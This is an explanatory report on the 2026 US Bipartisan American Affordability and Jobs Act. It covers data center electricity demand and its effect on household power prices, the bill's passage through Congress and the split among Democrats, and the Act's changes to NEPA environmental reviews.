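# The 2026 US energy permitting law and AI data centers

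## What was the 2026 permitting bill, and why did data centers figure in it?

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (the Act, or BAAJA in much of the press) is a United States law on permitting, the government reviews and approvals a project needs before construction. The Senate took up the bill on November 9, 2026, six days after midterm elections that Democrats won by wide margins, and President Trump signed it on December 3. The Act's central exchange is that energy projects of every kind, including gas pipelines and wind farms, get faster federal approval and face fewer lawsuits, while large data centers take on new duties to pay for grid equipment.

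*Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* (Geman, 2026) summarizes the Act's main provisions. The Act restricts lawsuits over permits and limits the scope and length of reviews under the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act. It protects permits that agencies have already issued, which renewable energy companies badly wanted after the Trump administration's moves against their projects. It also widens federal authority over certain large power lines. Oil and gas companies, renewable developers, business groups and many unions backed the bill, and large environmental groups fought it.

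Data centers' demand for power is one of the main arguments for building faster. Many voters also believe that households are already paying for that demand through their electric bills, which gave both parties a reason to want payment rules. The evidence for that belief is much more divided than the campaign suggested.

### Megawatts, wires and who controls them

The industry measures data centers in megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, a rate of electricity use. An average American household uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or a steady 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt of continuous supply covers a little over 800 homes. At full power, a 20-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as about 17,000 homes, and a 100-megawatt one as much as about 83,000. A data center of 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt, uses as much as about 830,000 homes, which is roughly the output of a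 large nuclear reactor. Few data centers run at full power, though. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts average use at around half of the connection capacity, because operators keep spare equipment and need room for maintenance.

After a power plant generates electricity, a transformer raises the voltage so that less energy is lost on the way. High-voltage transmission lines carry the electricity over long distances to substations, where other transformers lower the voltage, and local distribution networks deliver it to homes and shops. The largest data centers connect directly to the transmission system. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so the grid operator uses the cheapest available plants first and adds more expensive ones as demand rises. In regions with a wholesale market, the last plant added generally sets the price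 paid to all the plants that are running.

Control over this system is divided. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, wholesale power markets and interstate gas pipelines. States regulate what most utilities charge their retail customers (ratepayers), and states and local governments have traditionally decided where power plants and power lines may go. Utilities own the local wires and, in many states, the power plants. In much of the country, a grid operator runs the transmission system and wholesale market for many utilities. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, utilities do this themselves. Texas is an exception because its grid operator, ERCOT, runs a system that is almost entirely within the state and therefore mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

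A customer that uses as much power as a town and connects directly to the transmission system does not fit this division well, because the states regulate the sale of power to that customer and FERC regulates the lines. How to connect such customers was already in dispute when Congress was working on the bill. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that on June 18, 2026, FERC issued six orders finding that major grid operators' rules for these connections appeared inadequate. FERC told the operators to address five problems, including costs shifted onto other customers and the treatment of data centers located beside their own power plants. FERC's David LaCerte warned that the agency would impose solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems.

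### What NEPA requires

Much of the argument over permitting concerns one statute, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970. NEPA requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. It applies only where a federal agency has a decision to make, as with a pipeline that needs FERC's approval, a solar farm on federal land or a power line through a national forest. A data center on private land may not need a NEPA review, even when the interstate pipeline that supplies its power plant does.

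Agencies study a project more thoroughly when they expect it to do more harm. The lowest level of review is a categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions, such as routine maintenance, that the agency has already found to have no significant effect. The agency writes no study for the individual case. Where the effects are uncertain, staff prepare an environmental assessment, a shorter document that ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to study the project further. A project with significant effects needs an environmental impact statement, which compares alternatives, is released to the public in draft, and has often taken years to complete.

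Under NEPA, an agency can approve a damaging project as long as it first studies the environmental effects. The law is enforced largely through the courts. Opponents can sue on the ground that the agency left something out, and a judge who agrees can set the approval aside until the agency fixes the study. Supporters of an overhaul blame the process for years of delay. ABC News' *Senate advances sweeping energy legislation in first major action since midterm elections* (2026) reported that many environmental organizations feared the bill would weaken environmental safeguards and make it harder for communities to challenge approvals.

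### How much power data centers use

For most of two decades, American electricity demand barely grew, and few people outside the industry cared how fast anyone could build a power line. Data centers are a large part of why that changed. In June 2026, Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent of the total.

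The forecast is a bottom-up estimate based on shipments of servers and AI chips, the power each machine draws, the years it stays in service, and the cooling and other equipment around it. If the AI servers that answer users' requests work harder, and draw more power while idle, than the central case assumes, the 2030 figure rises to 782 terawatt-hours. If operators retire AI chips after four years instead of five, it falls to 590. With every input at its lowest or highest value, the forecast ranges from 521 to 843 terawatt-hours, or 9.5 to 15.3 percent of US electricity.

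Other forecasts are similar, with some exceptions. In *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, expects 9 to 17 percent by 2030. Its range for 2030 demand is 60 percent higher than its earlier scenarios. The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, expects slower growth. In *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026), it projects that server energy use, excluding cooling, will not reach 446 to 818 terawatt-hours until 2050.

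Nobody knows how many of the announced projects will be built. Utilities project 166 gigawatts of added demand by 2030, up from 24 gigawatts in their forecasts of a few years ago, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act*, a fact sheet on a separate bill. In Texas, the queue of large users seeking a connection has reached 438 gigawatts, Utility Dive reported. That is about three times the 148 gigawatts of connections that Smith and colleagues calculate for all US data centers combined in 2030, so a large part of the Texas queue will presumably never be built. Data centers account for 33 percent of the projected growth in electricity use between 2024 and 2030, and other uses for the rest, based on a comparison of the Berkeley figures with the national reliability forecast.

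### Why household power prices have risen

American households paid an average of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, 4.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to preliminary EIA figures cited in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Electric rates had already risen 7.1 percent in 2025, according to EIA data quoted in Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms*. The research firm Rhodium Group puts the increase in residential prices since 2019 at 33 percent. Average prices for all customers rose only 8 percent from 2010 to 2020.

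General inflation explains much of the rise in electricity prices. Between 2021 and 2024, average electricity prices grew 5.2 percent a year while core consumer prices grew 5.8 percent, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). In 2025, electricity prices rose faster than inflation. A Columbia University literature review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, attributes this to a range of regional causes, not growing demand alone. In California, for instance, wildfire costs caused most of the increase. Rhodium Group also cites gas exports and armed conflict, which threaten the supply of cheap domestic gas, as well as grid investment and the rising cost of wind and solar equipment. More increases are coming, because utilities have further rate requests pending and state regulators have approved 64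 percent of the dollar value requested over the past five years, according to a Berkeley Lab finding reported in *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher* (Martucci, 2026).

Economists disagree about whether data centers raised or lowered household electricity prices. Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at the Electric Power Research Institute, estimate that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowers residential prices by about 0.4 percent, which adds up to roughly 6 percent for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. The reasoning is that most of a utility's costs are fixed, so a new customer who buys a lot of power helps pay for existing wires and plants and reduces everyone else's share.

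A simple comparison of states would not show this, because developers may choose places where power is already cheap. The three economists therefore used the mileage that a 1947 interstate highway plan gave to each state. That mileage helps predict where data centers were built, and the economists argue that it has no effect of its own on power prices once population and economic output are held constant. It is a rather weak predictor (its F statistic is 7.8, and researchers usually want at least 10), but the result holds in a test designed for weak predictors. Highway mileage may also reflect terrain or distance, which affect grid costs in other ways.

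Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the opposite effect. Using utility data from 2010 to 2024, they estimated that the arrival of data centers raised household prices by 2.1 percent, EconoTimes reported. Across all types of customer, the increase was 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities, smaller at publicly owned ones and absent at cooperatives. It was larger in states that had deregulated power generation. The 2.1 percent household increase is small next to the 33 percent rise since 2019, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ. By either study's estimate, data centers were at most a minor cause of the national increase up to 2024.

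Both datasets end before the sharpest known effect reached customers. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants for promising to be available, and the price for the year from June 2025 hit a record. Growth in data center demand was the dominant cause, according to *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

In *Processing Power*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor simulated which power plants would run each hour with and without data centers, and found that existing data centers had also raised wholesale prices, by 2 to 6 percent on average. By 2028 the increase could reach 20 percent with moderate construction, and 50 percent if developers build all the data centers they have proposed and run them at high capacity. EconoTimes later reported increases of 6.9 percent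 by 2025 and 12.3 percent by 2028, which it attributed to a Dallas Fed paper, probably a revised draft of the same one. Household bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices because they also cover the cost of power lines.

These results conflict largely because the studies consider different time spans. Kay and colleagues take the available power plants as given and examine what happens when rising demand requires more expensive plants to run. Watten and colleagues study a decade in which utilities could build new plants, which often cost less per unit than the old ones. Their mechanism works only while nothing prevents new construction, and they warn that supply constraints could reverse it. This is the economic case for putting permitting and data centers in the same bill. If power plants and lines are built as fast as data centers, prices may hold or even fall. Otherwise,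 existing customers bid against the data centers for a fixed supply.

Zhou and colleagues modeled 371 data center projects announced in Texas, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. They found that serving them would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs in the summer season, about 9 percent of the national average price. Higher wholesale prices made up 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges 32 percent. When the model allowed new gas plants next to the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. A law that charges data centers for grid upgrades would therefore address only the smaller source of the increase.

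### Data centers in the 2026 campaign

Anticipating the anger, seven large technology firms signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to protect ratepayers from the costs of their data centers. The Senate committee's fact sheet dismissed such commitments as "just a promise", with no rule on how the money would be paid.

Voters were not much reassured. On November 3, people in 10 states voted on 47 local data center measures. The side favoring restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes, according to a count by the pollster Lundry (2026) in *Data Center Doldrums*. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn the city council's rezoning of 546 acres, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. In the CBS exit poll, majorities of both parties opposed a data center in their own community, including 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of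 Republicans.

Midterm campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 favored stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

It is harder to say whether the issue moved many votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called data centers a major factor. But in a survey that OpenAI paid for, only 3 percent named them as the most important issue. Lundry recounts that the survey also tested the effect of question wording. When half the respondents were asked directly how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, 57 percent said a lot or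 some. The other half were first given the chance to say that the issue had played no part, and 33 percent of them reported any influence.

Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living, and that a data center was the one source of financial pressure people could see and vote down. The survey fits that interpretation. Higher electricity bills were the top worry, at 23 percent, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid, at 15 percent each. The permitting bill's four sponsors, two from each party, had negotiated it weeks before the election, and on November 7 they released amendments meant to win over more of their colleagues.

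## How did the bill get through Congress, and why did Democrats split?

The House passed its own permitting bill, the SPEED Act (H.R. 4776), in December 2025. Bruce Westerman, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Natural Resources Committee, wrote it to speed up NEPA reviews. The bill amended only NEPA and had no rules for power lines or for what data centers pay.

The SPEED Act followed the usual House process, according to the official record on GovInfo, the federal publishing service. Westerman introduced it in July 2025. His committee held a hearing in September, then met in November to consider amendments and approved the bill 25 to 18. The full House debated several amendments and passed the bill 221 to 196 on December 18, minutes after a Democratic motion to send it back to committee failed by five votes.

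Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. So any permitting law needed at least seven votes from Democrats or the two independents who sit with them, and a bill that only loosened NEPA gave those senators little reason to support it.

### The September deal

The House sent the SPEED Act to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, where Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, is chair and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island is the senior Democrat. They wrote a much broader bill with the energy committee's chair, Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, and its senior Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The four introduced it on September 30, 2026, as S. 5653.

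Each sponsor made a different case for the bill in the joint announcement, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*. Lee said Americans once built the Hoover Dam in years, and blamed the permitting system for projects now taking decades. Capito talked about reliable energy and jobs. Heinrich promised faster decisions on energy projects, and said the bill would keep formal consultation of tribes and make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they require. Whitehouse said the bill would "flood the grid with clean, affordable energy", and also called it a compromise.

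Republicans gained the limits on reviews and lawsuits, and Democrats gained the transmission and data center rules. Both parties wanted protection for permits already issued. Democrats were worried about wind and solar projects, and Republicans about pipelines such as Keystone XL, whose permit President Biden had revoked on his first day in office in 2021. In a statement published by his office in *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (Turton, 2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson listed the Republican gains as firm deadlines for reviews, an end to activists using the courts to kill projects, and permits that nobody can cancel for political reasons. He also presented the bill as a matter of national security in the competition with China.

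President Trump wanted pipelines, mines and power plants built faster, and on the day before the first Senate vote he urged senators to pass the bill. He was much less keen on what Democrats were getting from it. His administration had spent nearly $4 billion paying energy companies to abandon offshore wind projects, ABC News reported, and Whitehouse said a provision in the bill would end those payments. When reporters told Trump on November 9 that the bill covered wind, he gave Democrats who distrusted the deal more reason for doubt, replying that it "hasn't been fully negotiated" and that he would not approve wind turbines.

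### The substitute of November 7

Four days after the election, the sponsors released a substitute amendment, a complete replacement text. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's release, *Heinrich, Whitehouse, Capito, Lee Release Substitute Amendment*, described the edits as clarifying, conforming and technical, but the senators quoted in it were looking for votes. Capito said the changes would "further build support". Heinrich said he had worked in comments from tribes and from people in his state. Whitehouse thanked labor and environmental organizations, tribal leaders and members of both chambers, while Lee stressed the work with Trump and the House.

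Capito also said that the substitute preserved the bill's foundation, which limited how many Democrats it could win. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, for example, supports overhauling permitting and helped write parts of the bill. She voted no on final passage because the sponsors had not removed the bill's historic preservation section, which she believes undermines tribal sovereignty and consultation.

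### Why an energy law has the number of a tax bill

Congress passed the permitting law by putting its text into H.R. 2347, an unrelated tax bill. Representatives Lloyd Smucker, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Gwen Moore, a Wisconsin Democrat, introduced that bill in March 2025 to exempt damages won by survivors of sexual abuse from income tax. The House passed it by voice vote on April 27, 2026, and it sat on the Senate's calendar until November 10, when Senate leaders offered an amendment that replaced its whole text with the permitting bill. The tax provision is now the last 6 of 488 pages, according to *The BAAJA Hides a Massive Permitting Overhaul Inside a Survivors Bill* (Branham and colleagues, 2026), published in The Politics Chicks, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill.

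Congressional leaders often use a bill as a shell in this way. The House had already passed H.R. 2347, so it could complete passage with a single vote to agree to the Senate's amendment. Time was short, because any bill that had not become law when that Congress ended on January 3, 2027, would have to be reintroduced. Leaders may also have chosen a House tax bill for a constitutional reason: bills that raise revenue must begin in the House, so using one is safer when the Senate's text might touch on revenue.

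The Politics Chicks and colleagues think the motive was to let supporters accuse anyone who voted no of voting against survivors. They offer no evidence of intent, and saving time is enough to explain the choice. Their complaint about the title is fairer. The Senate never changed the title, so the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026), the official list of how each senator voted, still describes the bill as an amendment to the tax code.

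### The votes

Press reports described the 73-25 vote of November 9 as the vote to take up the bill. Strictly, it was a vote to end debate on whether to take it up, as the U.S. Senate's *Recent Floor Activity* (2026) records. (A vote to end debate is called cloture.) The Senate agreed to take up the bill the next evening, with 17 members absent. The main roll calls, from the SPEED Act to the final House vote, were these:

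| Date | Chamber | Question | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 18, 2025 | House | Pass the SPEED Act | Majority | 221–196 |
| Nov 9, 2026 | Senate | End debate on taking up H.R. 2347 | 60 votes | 73–25 |
| Nov 10 | Senate | Take up H.R. 2347 | Majority | 62–21 |
| Nov 16 | Senate | End debate on the substitute | 60 votes | 70–27 |
| Nov 18 | Senate | Waive budget rules | 60 votes | 70–26 |
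| Nov 18 | Senate | Adopt the substitute | Majority | 69–27 |
| Nov 18 | Senate | End debate on the bill | 60 votes | 65–31 |
| Nov 19 | Senate | Pass the bill | Majority | 62–33 |
| Dec 1 | House | Agree to the Senate's text | Majority | 249–176 |

On final passage, 47 Republicans, 14 Democrats and Angus King, an independent from Maine, voted yes. The 14 included Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate. Press counts of 15 Democrats include King, who sits with the party. Thirty Democrats voted no, as did Bernie Sanders, the other independent, and two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. Five senators did not vote.

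Democratic support shrank in the final week. On November 16, Democrats split 20 to 24 on ending debate, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Seventy Senators Close Debate on a Permitting Bill Riding a Tax Bill* (2026). Three days later, six of those 20 voted against the bill: Richard Blumenthal, Kirsten Gillibrand, Andy Kim, Jon Ossoff, Jeanne Shaheen and Raphael Warnock. Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026), which compares all seven Senate roll calls, warns against reading a motive into the change, since the votes were on different questions. Still, the vote that could most easily have killed the bill was the November 18 vote to end debate, which passed with five votes to spare. Final passage needed only a simple majority, so a no vote then was much less likely to stop the bill.

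Home-state interests do not explain the split very well. Nine of the 14 Democrats who voted yes have a Democratic colleague from the same state who voted no. In New Mexico, Ben Ray Luján opposed the bill that his fellow senator, Heinrich, had negotiated. Presidential ambition does not explain the split any better. Among Democrats who might run in 2028, Ruben Gallego, Elissa Slotkin and Amy Klobuchar voted yes, and Cory Booker, Mark Kelly, Ossoff and Warnock voted no, according to a reporter's tally carried in More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*.

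### The amendments that never got a vote

Senators filed 173 amendments, but the Senate adopted none from rank-and-file members. Senate procedure limits how many amendments can be pending at once, and the majority leader, who has the right to speak first, can fill every place with his own. John Thune, the Republican leader, did this, according to The Politics Chicks and colleagues, and after that no other senator could get a vote on an amendment without his cooperation.

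Oregon's two Democrats, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, held up final passage that week to press for votes on their amendments anyway. One amendment would have banned data centers on public lands, and another would have stopped the administration from canceling clean energy grants for political reasons. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that the Republican majority blocked the effort, and that Merkley accused the bill's sponsors of breaking a promise of "a robust amendment process". Hawley, a Republican, had drafted four amendments to protect landowners, mainly farmers, and said he opposed the bill partly because they were denied votes.

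On November 19, according to Bommarito Consulting, senators objected to a proposed agreement on amendment votes and to a late package of changes from the bill's managers. Right after passage, Democrats tried to add a package that included data center protections, but another objection blocked it. Merkley's charge has some merit. Warnock, who had helped advance the bill, also said he had hoped for an amendment process and did not get one. But Thune controlled the floor, and a single senator can block a unanimous consent request, so the two Democratic sponsors could not have secured amendment votes on their own.

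The other complaint about process was that the bill had skipped committee review. No committee held a hearing or markup on S. 5653. Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, called it a "backroom deal" that sponsors were rushing through the lame duck, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. The SPEED Act had gone through both steps, but it dealt only with NEPA. The Senate's text also covered clean water, endangered species, transmission, nuclear licensing and historic preservation.

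To the extent that the sponsors gave an answer, they said they had consulted widely. Lee cited years of work in Congress and many months of negotiation, and Whitehouse pointed to all the groups whose comments had shaped the substitute. This consultation may well have improved the text, but it does not replace a hearing, because the public cannot see who asked for what and people who disagree never have to answer each other.

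### Now, or next Congress?

Much of the Democrats' disagreement was over timing. They were about to take control of both chambers, and Republican leaders wanted the bill finished before then.

The first reason to act at once was that Trump would still be president in 2027. A Democratic Congress could write a bill it preferred, but the bill would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. In the Senate it would presumably still need some Republican votes to reach 60. This matters most for the permit protections, which restrain Trump's own administration. He had no reason to accept them except as part of a trade, which he was willing to make in November 2026.

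Delay was also harmful, because the administration was buying out wind projects, developers could not be sure that their permits would last, and household power bills were still rising. "Americans can't afford to wait for lower electricity prices", Heinrich said. The renewable developers who backed the bill presumably knew what was holding them back, and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, also supported it. New transmission matters a lot to Democrats who care about the climate, because the best sites for wind and solar power are often far from the cities that need the electricity.

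Merkley, Wyden and others thought the party was getting too little in return for its support. The sponsors had struck their deal in September, when Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, and voters had since changed the balance. MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) noted that Republican leaders were in a hurry because supporters would otherwise have to start over under Democratic control. Such urgency usually allows the other side to win more concessions. Warnock said he believed senators could negotiate a better bill in the next Congress.

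Democrats also disputed what the deal was worth. Merkley argued that adding more renewable power to the grid does not tackle climate change if the same law promotes burning more fossil fuels. The law protects permits for gas pipelines as well as wind farms, so a future Democratic president would find it harder to undo approvals by Trump's agencies. Environmental groups quoted in Common Dreams' *Jeffries Isn't Whipping Democratic Caucus Against Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) warned that the bill could lock in projects that the administration had approved hurriedly or illegally. The limits on reviews and lawsuits would last beyond Trump's term, but for the next two years Democrats' gains depended on agencies under a president who had just said he would not approve wind turbines.

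Trump's veto seriously weakens the case for waiting, at least as a way to restrain his own officials. It does not show that the September terms were the best Democrats could get. Trump and the oil and gas industry would still have wanted faster pipelines in January, and Democrats could have asked for more in return, such as Merkley's amendment on canceled grants. The two camps disagreed mainly about how much more Trump would have accepted, which no one knows.

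### The House vote and the signature

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said before the first Senate vote that the bill "falls short", and on December 1 he said that some of its changes to NEPA had "gone way too far". He and the other House Democratic leaders announced that they would vote no, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. They said that the bill would damage NEPA and tribal sovereignty, and that it did not legally guarantee that the administration would follow through on low-carbon projects. They also said that the bill "eliminates judicial review", which is an exaggeration. Opponents of a project can still sue, but they generally have to file within 150 days.

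Other Democrats had more specific objections. Frank Pallone of New Jersey feared the bill would let the immigration enforcement agency build a detention center in his state without restriction. Brittany Pettersen of Colorado said it cleared the way for Trump's plans for oil, gas and data centers on public lands. Jared Huffman of California, the senior Democrat on Westerman's committee, called it the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, also opposed the bill.

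However, Jeffries did not press his members to follow him. Forty-six Democrats voted yes and 165 voted no. Chastain (2026) reported in *House Passes Permitting Reform Bill With 46 Democrats Joining Republicans* that the 46 included two former members of the party's House leadership, James Clyburn and Steny Hoyer. Eleven Republicans also voted no. The 202 Republicans and one independent who voted yes were too few to pass the bill without Democrats. To defeat it, Jeffries would have had to persuade 37 of the 46 to vote no. That would have been difficult because, as Geman (2026) reported in *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*, the party's allies were divided over the bill.

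The House accepted the Senate's text unchanged. Any amendment would have sent the bill back to the Senate with a month left. Congress presented it to Trump on December 3, according to *HR 2347* (2025) on LegiList, a federal legislation tracker, and he signed it the same day.

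## How does the Act change federal environmental reviews?

The Act is the third large change to NEPA in less than four years. Congress amended the statute in June 2023 as part of a deal to raise the federal debt ceiling, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court sharply limited what judges can demand of an agency's study. Several rules that supporters of faster permitting had long wanted, including deadlines of one and two years, were already law when Trump signed the Act. The Act mainly reduces the number of projects that need a full study and adds deadlines for the steps around it.

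Agencies had also lost their shared NEPA regulations. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, had maintained them for nearly five decades but rescinded them all on April 11, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*. Under the Act, each agency has 180 days to revise its own procedures, and CEQ is to promote a standard approach. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) gives the deadline as June 1, 2027.

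### Which projects need a review

NEPA applies to a "major Federal action", a phrase Congress first defined in the statute in 2023. The definition excludes projects with little federal money or involvement where the agency cannot control the outcome. It also excludes decisions in which the agency has no discretion.

The Act adds to these exclusions. Some are quite narrow, according to a list of the November 7 changes that Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees compiled. Federally funded broadband lines no longer need a review if they follow a right-of-way that an agency has already studied. Projects with Transportation Department money are exempt only if the federal share is under $10 million, and projects financed through two large federal loan programs for roads and railways still count as federal actions.

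Another change, which may matter more, lets an agency skip the NEPA document if a state, a tribe or another federal program has done a "functionally equivalent" review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the September bill. Courts had long accepted this reasoning for some decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but not as a general rule. The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder objects that the bill set no standard for how good a state's review must be. His *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) counts these substitutions among the changes that would make NEPA review "largely meaningless". That seems too strong, since equivalence is itself a standard, but agencies and courts will have to decide how strict it is.

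Whether a power plant needs a federal review often depends on its site. No federal agency licenses gas plants. The state usually issues a gas plant's air permit, and even when a federal agency does, a 1974 law exempts Clean Air Act decisions from NEPA. A gas plant therefore needs a federal review only if the project requires some other federal approval, such as for filling wetlands or running a power line across a national forest. A nuclear plant always needs a federal license, and a solar farm on federal land needs a right-of-way from the Interior Department.

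### When a data center needs one

A data center on private land that buys its power from the grid usually needs no federal approval, and so no NEPA review. It needs a review when a federal agency has to make a decision about the data center itself, which happens if the developer wants to fill wetlands, lease federal land or connect to the lines of a federal power agency such as the Bonneville Power Administration. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and leasing that land is a federal decision.

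Federal money can also trigger a NEPA review of a data center, though less easily than before. Under an order Trump signed in July 2025, agencies presume that aid covering less than half of the project's cost does not give the government enough control to require a review.

More often, only the power supply needs a federal review, for example because it depends on a new interstate pipeline or a reactor. But if a data center stands on dry private land and runs its own gas turbines on fuel from a pipeline within one state, the developer may be able to build the whole complex without a NEPA study. The Act speeds up federal reviews, so it does not change anything for a project that has none.

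### Choosing the lead agency

Suppose a developer plans a gas plant to supply a data center. The developer needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers because construction would fill three acres of wetland, and another from the Forest Service because the plant's power line would cross a national forest.

Since 2023, agencies reviewing the same project have had to choose one of them to lead and, as far as practicable, write a single document. They consider which agency is most involved, which has the power to approve or reject the project, and which knows most about its environmental effects. If they have not chosen within 45 days of a request, the developer can ask CEQ to decide within 40 days. A developer who makes both requests should therefore have a lead agency within about three months.

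The Act lets a state or tribal agency serve as lead agency if federal law has given it authority to do the review. Under the 2023 amendments, states and tribes could act only as joint leads beside a federal agency. The lead agency's decision on the level of review now binds the other agencies, so if the Army Corps of Engineers leads a review and decides that a short assessment is enough, the Forest Service cannot insist on a full impact statement. The other agencies must also comment during the review rather than in a separate stage afterward.

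### Categorical exclusions

The lead agency next decides how much study the project needs. Most federal decisions get no individual study because they fall under a categorical exclusion. NEPA still applies to these decisions, according to a Congressional Research Service report. Agencies have to check whether unusual circumstances make a particular case more harmful than usual.

Until now, an agency normally created an exclusion by gathering evidence that a type of work was harmless, proposing the exclusion and publishing it. The 2023 amendments let a second agency adopt the exclusion after consulting the first and notifying the public. The Act redefines an exclusion as a category that an agency has found harmless or that Congress "has deemed by statute" to be so (U.S. Senate, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2026). Congress had created exclusions by statute before, but NEPA's own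 definition now includes them.

The Act creates new exclusions for several kinds of energy work. In *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls exclusions appropriate for reconductoring (replacing the wires on existing towers with ones that carry more power) and for upgrades to existing gas pipelines. In *BAAJA and NEPA* (2026), Johansson cites an analysis for Congress that also lists geothermal tests and small infrastructure repairs, and warns that each exclusion has conditions. For instance, an entirely new pipeline does not qualify as an upgrade.

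The Act also lets agencies combine exclusions by applying different ones to different parts of a project. Before, a project with two harmless parts could still need a study if no single exclusion covered both. However, agencies cannot combine overlapping exclusions that have caps on size, acreage or cost, so a developer cannot use two five-acre exclusions to clear ten acres.

A developer can also ask for more study than the agency planned by requesting an impact statement instead of an environmental assessment. Opponents often challenge an assessment by arguing that the agency should have written an impact statement, so a developer who expects a lawsuit may prefer to remove that argument at the start.

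### What the agency must study

If no exclusion applies, the statute requires the agency to study the project's "reasonably foreseeable" effects and a reasonable range of alternatives, including the harm from not building. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments* (2025) sets out this wording, most of which dates from 2023.

For years the hardest question was which effects counted as "foreseeable." A new pipeline, for example, makes it easier for the power plant it serves to burn gas. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FERC should have estimated the greenhouse gas emissions from Florida power plants that a new pipeline would supply, or explained why it could not.

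The Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway meant to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The same appeals court still set the approval aside because the board had not fully analyzed the extra oil drilling in the basin or the refining of that oil on the Gulf Coast.

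All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion for five of them held that courts must give agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail. It also held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as a new oil field, even if the project under review makes them more likely. The other three justices reasoned more narrowly that the board had no duty to study what others did with the oil, because it could not lawfully have rejected the railway on that basis.

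*Seven County* was already the law 18 months before the Act, and it matters a great deal for data centers. When FERC reviews a pipeline to a gas plant, it can probably treat the plant as a separate project and leave out its emissions. The data center that uses the power is even further removed from the pipeline. An agency may still choose to study these effects, and a court would probably uphold that choice too, but opponents can no longer count on a judge to require such a study.

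The Act adds several limits to NEPA. The law's purposes section now refers to effects "on the human environment of the United States". Agencies could read this as permission to ignore harm abroad, including most of the damage from greenhouse gases, but it is too early to know whether courts will agree. Under the same section, NEPA produces an informational document and requires no particular outcome, which the Supreme Court had already held in 1989.

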